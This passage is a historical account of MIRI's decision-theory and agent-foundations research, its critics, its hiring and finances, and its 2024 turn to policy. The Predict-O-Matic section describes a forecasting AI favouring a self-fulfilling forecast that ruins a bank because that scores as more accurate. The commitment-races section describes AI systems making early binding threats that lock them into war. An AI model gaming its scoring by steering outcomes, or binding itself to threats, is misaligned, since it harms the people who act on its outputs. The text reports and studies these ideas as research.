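William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, took up the dispute in September 2019 with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill (2019) describes a choice between two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the player to death if he takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the player and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that he would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

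CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the player's procedure had produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, there would be no bomb, and the player would save $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

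Demski replied that one should judge a choice by the odds stated in the problem, before the predictor has acted. A player disposed to take Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, compared with a player disposed to take Right, who pays practically every time. By this standard, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared the player who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

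A MIRI employee posting as Vaniver argued that Guaranteed Payoffs would also rule out good bets. Suppose a predictor offers $2 against $1 on a fair coin, but pays only people it predicts would pay if they lost. Someone who keeps their word gains an average of 50 cents per bet, while a follower of Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays them when they win.

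Wei Dai was less sure that MacAskill was wrong. If the simulated player also sees a bomb, the real player cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. A selfish person might take Right, reasoning that a simulation ends harmlessly whatever it chooses, so only the real person's fate matters. UDT cannot express this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai thought this might be a defect in a theory for humans, but that nobody needs to build an AI system with such values.

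These replies show that choosing Left follows from a coherent standard, but not that someone looking at the bomb should adopt that standard. MacAskill would keep most of its benefits by judging acts and characters separately, both by their causal effects. On his view, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person one is.

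MacAskill's objections to the vagueness of FDT are harder to answer. A predictor might base her prediction on nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She is not running anyone's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Several commenters accepted that result, but FDT also requires a fact about which physical processes run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before an answer only when ours does not. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the sign means there. Demski agreed that nobody had specified the logical counterfactuals FDT requires, and said this difficulty would be "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning" if another approach could avoid it. He did not think any could, since an agent that is itself a program may be able to prove what it will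 do.

The argument has continued, but positions have changed little. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) both answer the bomb case, while *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the claim that the theory is too underspecified to recommend anything. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps FDT's practical advice but drops the claim that FDT is a decision theory. On this view, a person who takes Left is cooperating with their past self, which is close to MacAskill's position.

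### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) presents a counterexample to several accounts of counterfactuals. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* had given an earlier version as mathematics, without the story.

An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which here means that PA is inconsistent. The payoff for crossing is +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and the payoff for staying off the bridge is 0. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do this, the payoff is *x*" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Demski notes that this design avoids the spurious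 proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses all the same.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing pays 0 or +10.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing. It can also check the agent's computation and prove that the agent crosses. So it proves that −10 equals 0 or +10, and is inconsistent.
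4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves "if Q is provable, then Q".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.
7. The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that staying off pays 0, and does not cross.

As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so the bridge was safe. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not fault it for staying off the bridge, because it acts only on proofs and PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

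The same argument defeats even an agent that weighs probabilities. Such an agent cannot evaluate an action it gives probability zero, as the five-and-ten problem showed. The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it is certain it will not take. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of this rule, the agent again proves that crossing is bad. It stays off the bridge even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. This is plainly a mistake, because the agent never weighs the risk.

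Experience does not solve this problem. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction and occasional random exploration may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument against crossing and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which does no logical reasoning, can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing is high enough.

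One commenter thought it was sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved itself consistent and is therefore inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering an odd move has to work out where it leads without first assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise, the player will reject good moves merely because they do not expect to make them. This seems right, and it identifies what is wrong with the agent's counterfactual, but it does not supply a better one. Dropping the chicken rule would allow spurious proofs again, which are a much more common problem than trolls.

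Demski later sided with EDT on what counterfactuals are. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski 2021) argues that one can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. This view leaves Troll Bridge unsolved, as he says, because evidential agents are among those that refuse to cross.

### Demski's turn to learning

Demski had tried for more than two years to combine UDT with logical induction. In *November 2019 Research Thoughts*, Demski (2019) says he changed his mind around December 2018. He had come to doubt the classical approach, which settles what an agent believes and then asks separately how it should decide. He turned to learning theory, the branch of machine learning that proves limits on how badly a learner can do. MIRI (2019) told donors about the change in December 2019, in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser*.

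Demski (2019) argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an updateless agent is supposed to fix its policy before it learns anything, but thinking is also a way of learning. If the agent chooses after little thought, it relies on poor beliefs, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. If it thinks for longer, it has already updated on what it worked out.

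The second reason concerns other agents. An updateless agent does well against an opponent who only reacts, because it can commit to a policy and leave the opponent to adjust. But two updateless agents each try to settle their policy before the other does, while also trying to understand how the other will respond. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". They also cannot rely on a shared starting point, since nothing ensures that the two will have the same assumptions after setting aside all they know.

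Game theorists usually explain how players come to expect the same outcome by assuming that they have played before, either in reality or in imagination. Demski concluded from this that coordination requires learning. He still thought UDT was right about many single-agent problems, and suggested designing agents that learn to behave as UDT recommends. But by the folk theorem, repeated play allows a vast range of stable outcomes, many of them bad for everyone.

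Kosoy had worked on this approach for longer and expected more from it. She thought learning theory would resolve essentially all of MIRI's decision problems except coordination among several players. Demski thought some others would remain. One was counterlogical mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money because a mathematical fact turned out one way, and would have paid the agent a large sum had it turned out the other way. An agent can learn from many coin flips because the results vary, but it can't learn from repetition here because a mathematical fact turns out the same way every time.

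Demski also explored decision markets with Caspar Oesterheld. In these markets, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the forecasts determine the choice. This work had produced no significant results by November 2019. Oesterheld later co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which showed that learning does not eliminate Newcomb's problem and similar problems. It proved that in some such environments, a common type of learner cannot settle on any optimal policy. Demski later returned to UDT in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT would keep their way of deciding over time.

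### Commitment races

Demski discussed his doubts with Daniel Kokotajlo, who turned them into a warning about conflict between AI systems. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, and before it has thought very much. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once.

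In the game of Chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same time, they crash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war.

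Kokotajlo considers the objection that clever systems would foresee this problem. He replies that systems are under pressure to commit before they become clever, because a commitment works only on those who have not yet made their own. Another objection is that humans seldom ruin themselves this way. He replies that humans cannot bind themselves as firmly as an AI system, which can alter its code. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

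Kokotajlo argues that concern for reputation doesn't necessarily prevent such races, because high enough stakes can outweigh it and committing first can be advantageous even in repeated games where reputation matters a lot. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, but nobody has clearly resolved it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent avoid simulating its rival until after making its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now defends the proposal only as a way to keep small disagreements from ending in disaster.

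### Learning with an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows what the learning approach could deliver. Kosoy presented it at a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, a leading conference in the field. The paper addresses the problem that an agent that learns by trial and error may make a mistake it cannot undo. In a simple example, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each round, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both.

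Most earlier guarantees applied only to environments without such traps, or used a performance measure that did not penalize the learner for entering them. Kosoy instead lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor, such as a human. The advisor must never enter a trap, but in every state it needs only some small minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis over a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the action might be a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead. It learns from what the advisor does and what happens next, discards hypotheses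 that become too improbable, and then picks again.

Kosoy proved a bound on the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it expects than an agent that knew the true world from the start. If the agent values rewards over a horizon of roughly *H* rounds, its total regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to its advisor grows like *H*^(1/4). With a horizon 16 times as long, the bound on total regret rises eightfold, so the bound per round halves, and the agent delegates only about twice as many times. The agent can perform far better than its advisor, who may choose well only occasionally.

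The result covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which an embedded agent cannot count on. Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the second limitation by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The agent then plans for the worst case that these hypotheses allow.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

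In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story posted on 15 October 2019, Demski questioned the idea that an AI system that only makes predictions needs no decision theory. People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of a low credit score, which makes borrowing more expensive and so makes the borrower more likely to go broke.

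When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, several different forecasts may each be accurate. For example, a bank might fail with probability 5 percent if the system announces 5 percent, while an announcement of 99 percent would start a run and make failure 99 percent likely. Both forecasts would be correct, but their average squared error, *p*(1 − *p*), would be 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 percent forecast. A system selected purely for accuracy would therefore do better by making the forecast that would almost certainly ruin the bank, even though nobody gave it any goal concerning banks.

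John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that a Predict-O-Matic might model itself as just another object in the world, without recognising that the object is itself. This would prevent deliberate manipulation, but training can still favour self-fulfilling forecasts. A more direct remedy is to hide some forecasts at random and score the system only on those, since a forecast that nobody reads cannot affect the result. The system then learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is less useful when people mean to act on it.

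In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, Wentworth (2019) proved that for every method that meets the logical induction criterion, some prediction market has prices that exactly match the method's probabilities. Wentworth expected the short proof to carry over to other settings, and suspected that many systems that nobody can exploit behave like markets rather than like a single agent with one set of goals.

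In December, Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published an algorithm and a series of proofs for counterfactual induction. Counterfactual induction adapts logical induction to the question of what would follow from a statement the agent may be able to refute, such as "the agent crosses the bridge."

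## Hiring, money and reported progress

MIRI kept most of its research private, but it reported every year on its staff, its finances and how it thought the research was going. Donors had little other information for judging the private research.

### The recruits

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff within two years. The new programme could use a large team better than agent foundations could, and the skills it needed were much easier to find. MIRI added three people in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer. In May 2019, Malo Bourgon thought the total number of hires would most likely reach six to eight by the end of the year.

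It reached eight. A ninth recruit was due in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20, though one of the people in that count was still on a six-month trial. MIRI (2019) announced five of the hires in its December newsletter. Its fundraising appeal that month gave the backgrounds of three of them and of the February recruit:

- Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, had designed a functional programming language called Coconut. He had been an intern at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google, Yelp and Ripple.
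- Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer, had worked at Google and OpenAI. He had contributed to OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 and to a debugger for the programming language Go.
- Rafe Kennedy had a degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and had worked at a data science startup. He came from the Effective Altruism Hotel, where he was an independent researcher on existential risk.
- Seraphina Nix, the February recruit, was about to graduate in mathematics from Oberlin College. She had done research on dark matter, on deep reinforcement learning and on teaching neural networks high school mathematics.

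Kmett moved to Berkeley in 2019 to work more closely with the others. His own goal was to create programming languages that are both fast and suited to mathematical proofs about what a program will do. Soares considered this goal very ambitious. Kmett also advised on MIRI's engineering projects and found recruits among the functional programmers who knew his work.

MIRI's appeal named nobody who had left the research team. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that some staff on the private programme were leaving, again without naming them. MIRI had planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, but its staff peaked in 2020.

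### AIRCS and a rejected applicant

MIRI drew most of its recruits from AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of 4.5-day workshops with all expenses paid. It ran them with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. They held eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and MIRI planned ten for 2020. MIRI reported that one participant from 2018 had joined full-time, four had become interns and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Each workshop had 15 to 20 participants, so the 2018 workshops led to one full-time hire from more than a hundred people, although several others went to work at other safety organisations.

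*AIRCS Workshop: How I Failed to Be Recruited at MIRI* is the logician Arthur Milchior's account of applying to MIRI. He applied after reading a February 2019 post in which Buck Shlegeris, who handled recruiting as well as research, urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. Milchior took an online programming quiz and had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher. MIRI then invited him to a workshop before deciding, and also asked him to do a two-day programming task. It paid him more for two hours of the task than a French doctoral student earns in a day.

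Participants spent much of the workshop on activities unrelated to AI, such as practising CFAR's techniques on problems from their own lives and sitting in "circles" where they tried to put their feelings into words. Milchior found this very awkward because MIRI was also considering him for a job. One of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the people helping him with it might have a say in whether MIRI hired him. Staff told him to treat the event as a chance to meet people rather than as an interview. A few days after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further for now.

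Milchior also left without knowing what he would have done at MIRI, or why its staff thought the danger from AI was so great. He had asked about the danger repeatedly, and one staff member told him that his questions showed he did not understand the risks.

Shlegeris replied that Milchior had misinterpreted several remarks, but confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but had invited him because he was very capable. Milchior answered that he would have liked to know this in advance. Anna Salamon of CFAR said that AIRCS also served people heading for other careers in AI safety, and that the organisers were making small adjustments in response to complaints. MIRI linked to the review and discussion in its February 2020 newsletter.

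This is one rejected applicant's account, and Milchior conceded that his memory of the week was imperfect. He was grateful for much of it, especially the care staff took with people who might find the subject frightening. But nobody disputed that he went through a quiz, two interviews, a paid test and a workshop without finding out what the job was. Soares had expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to judge candidates, and Milchior's case suggests that it also made it harder for them to evaluate MIRI as an employer.

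Kmett, who had attended eight to ten of the workshops, said in the same discussion that some of what he wanted to do did not work in private because he needed much more outside feedback. He therefore worked mostly at the edges of MIRI's programme, removing obstacles in neighbouring fields and helping on private projects where he had relevant experience.

### Spending and grants

Salaries made up most of MIRI's costs, so its spending grew with its staff. It also exceeded Bourgon's published forecast three years in a row:

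| Year | Forecast | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million, most likely $6.8 million | $7.7 million |

MIRI overspent deliberately in 2018. In late 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were high, donors had given far more than MIRI expected, and it used the extra money to recruit faster. It spent about $170,000 on nine research interns and about $300,000 on securing and renovating a larger office, and it raised the salaries of some staff who earned well below market rates. Much of the overspending in 2020 came from moving staff out of Berkeley and other COVID-19 precautions.

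Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest institutional donor. Its doubts about MIRI's research had softened after the paper on logical induction. In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and another $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy increased its grant to $2,652,500 in November, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). It had already awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Spread evenly over their terms, Open Philanthropy's two grants were worth about $2.6 million a year, or a little over two-fifths of MIRI's spending in 2019.

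Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and did not present the 2019 grant as a new assessment of the research. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2019. Dividing this by the $6.8 million budget for 2020 gives its runway, the time it could keep going without new income:

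$9.35 million / $6.8 million per year ≈ 1.4 years

MIRI actually spent $7.7 million in 2020, and at that rate the same money would have lasted 1.2 years. Neither figure suggests a crisis, since MIRI could expect further grants. Bourgon had been aiming for 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves, enough to promise salaries to new staff with confidence.

### The 2019 fundraiser

MIRI asked its supporters for $1 million in December 2019 and received $601,120. The previous year's campaign had raised $951,817, and the 2017 campaign $2.5 million. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, Colm Ó Riain, who ran its fundraising, listed eight possible causes:

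- Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for better prices.
- Some donors disagreed with the nondisclosure policy, or felt that without more published research they could not compare MIRI with other charities.
- Changes to US tax law had led some supporters to give different amounts or at different times.
- MIRI took part in only one campaign that matched donations, compared with three in 2018.
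- Donors may have thought that a larger MIRI had less use for each extra dollar.
- A handful of large gifts strongly affects the total each year, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.
- Some people who had been earning money in order to donate it had switched to working on the problems themselves.
- MIRI had previously encouraged supporters to give sooner rather than later, which may have brought some donations forward.

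Ó Riain said that MIRI did not know how much each of these factors mattered. Several donors had told him that secrecy was a problem for them, so it certainly cost MIRI some donations.

According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, about 37 percent of the 2018 total came from matching funds. Without them, the campaign would have raised about $600,000, almost exactly what MIRI received in 2019. The 2019 total also includes some matching money, so supporters' own gifts did fall, but the loss of matching funds could account for most of the difference between the two years. Cryptocurrency explains little of that difference, because its holders supplied only about 6 percent of the 2018 total, but it helps explain why both years fell so far short of 2017.

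MIRI had also announced its nondisclosure policy just before the 2018 campaign, which easily passed its main target of $500,000. Secrecy could still have hurt fundraising more in 2019, after donors had waited another year for results, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone.

The shortfall of about $400,000 equaled roughly three weeks of the 2020 budget. MIRI entered 2020 with enough reserves to last 1.2 to 1.4 years and kept most of its plans for growth. That year, Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant of $7,703,750, several times what MIRI had hoped to raise from its supporters in December 2019.

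### Garrabrant's scores

Early in 2018, Scott Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI's published work would make that year in each area of agent foundations. In May 2019, MIRI released his predictions alongside his assessment of the work it had published. A score of 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
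| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

No area did better than he had predicted. The best public result in decision theory was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players can read each other's programs, but doing so lowers their payoff. In robust delegation, Sam Eisenstat had solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that use logical induction.

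The largest gap was in embedded world-models. Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had made logical induction fit the ordinary Bayesian rules by building a Bayesian reasoner that regularly receives a logical inductor's beliefs and trusts them. MIRI admitted that this was "arguably cheating" and might bring no new benefits. Eisenstat had also found a Bayesian solution to one of the problems that had led MIRI to develop logical induction. Garrabrant gave that result a 2, but counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat produced it.

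MIRI warned against treating the scores as a measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions. That may account for some of the gap. The scores were also one researcher's judgement of his own organisation's work, but they were unflattering and unusually easy to check against a published list of results. MIRI registered no new predictions for 2019, saying it could not tell what it would disclose. This was a reasonable consequence of the policy, but it left outsiders with only verbal reports.

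### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI also described progress in its private programme as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

In December 2019, Soares told donors that progress that year had been slower than expected but felt steady. He said he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. For example, they might find that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and other orderings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected more exciting results by then, and was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his theoretical frameworks. He still expected such results "reasonably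 soon".

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the reason for giving up, because he thought the field had to solve alignment before someone built AGI. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few researchers stayed on to try to rescue the projects.

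This outcome shows that Soares's sense of becoming less confused was a poor predictor of success, because a researcher can clear up many misunderstandings and still be no closer to a method that works. That does not mean he misled donors in 2019. He had told them he was disappointed, and he abandoned his own favoured programme a year later.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he thought this slowed it down significantly. He added that some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had introduced the secrecy policy because he believed it would speed the research up. Demski worked mainly on the public side, so his view is not an assessment of the private programme, but he had experience of highly secretive work at MIRI.

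### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest for any year from 2019 to 2023, according to MIRI (2024). It held no formal fundraiser in these years because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021.

Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, and Soares became president. At the start of 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. One staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should turn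 to technical work that regulators could use.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Garrabrant and the others planned to continue as independent researchers. Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon and continued to study when one intelligent agent can trust another, including a later version of itself.

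In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It raised about $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, mostly on operations, public outreach and research into how governments could stop the development of superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

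In 2026, MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. MIRI also compiled a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China was willing to coordinate on AI, and updated it in October. Brad Sherman, a US representative, had held up the book in Congress in January, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Soares continued to campaign in public. He had stopped saving for retirement because he believed AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).
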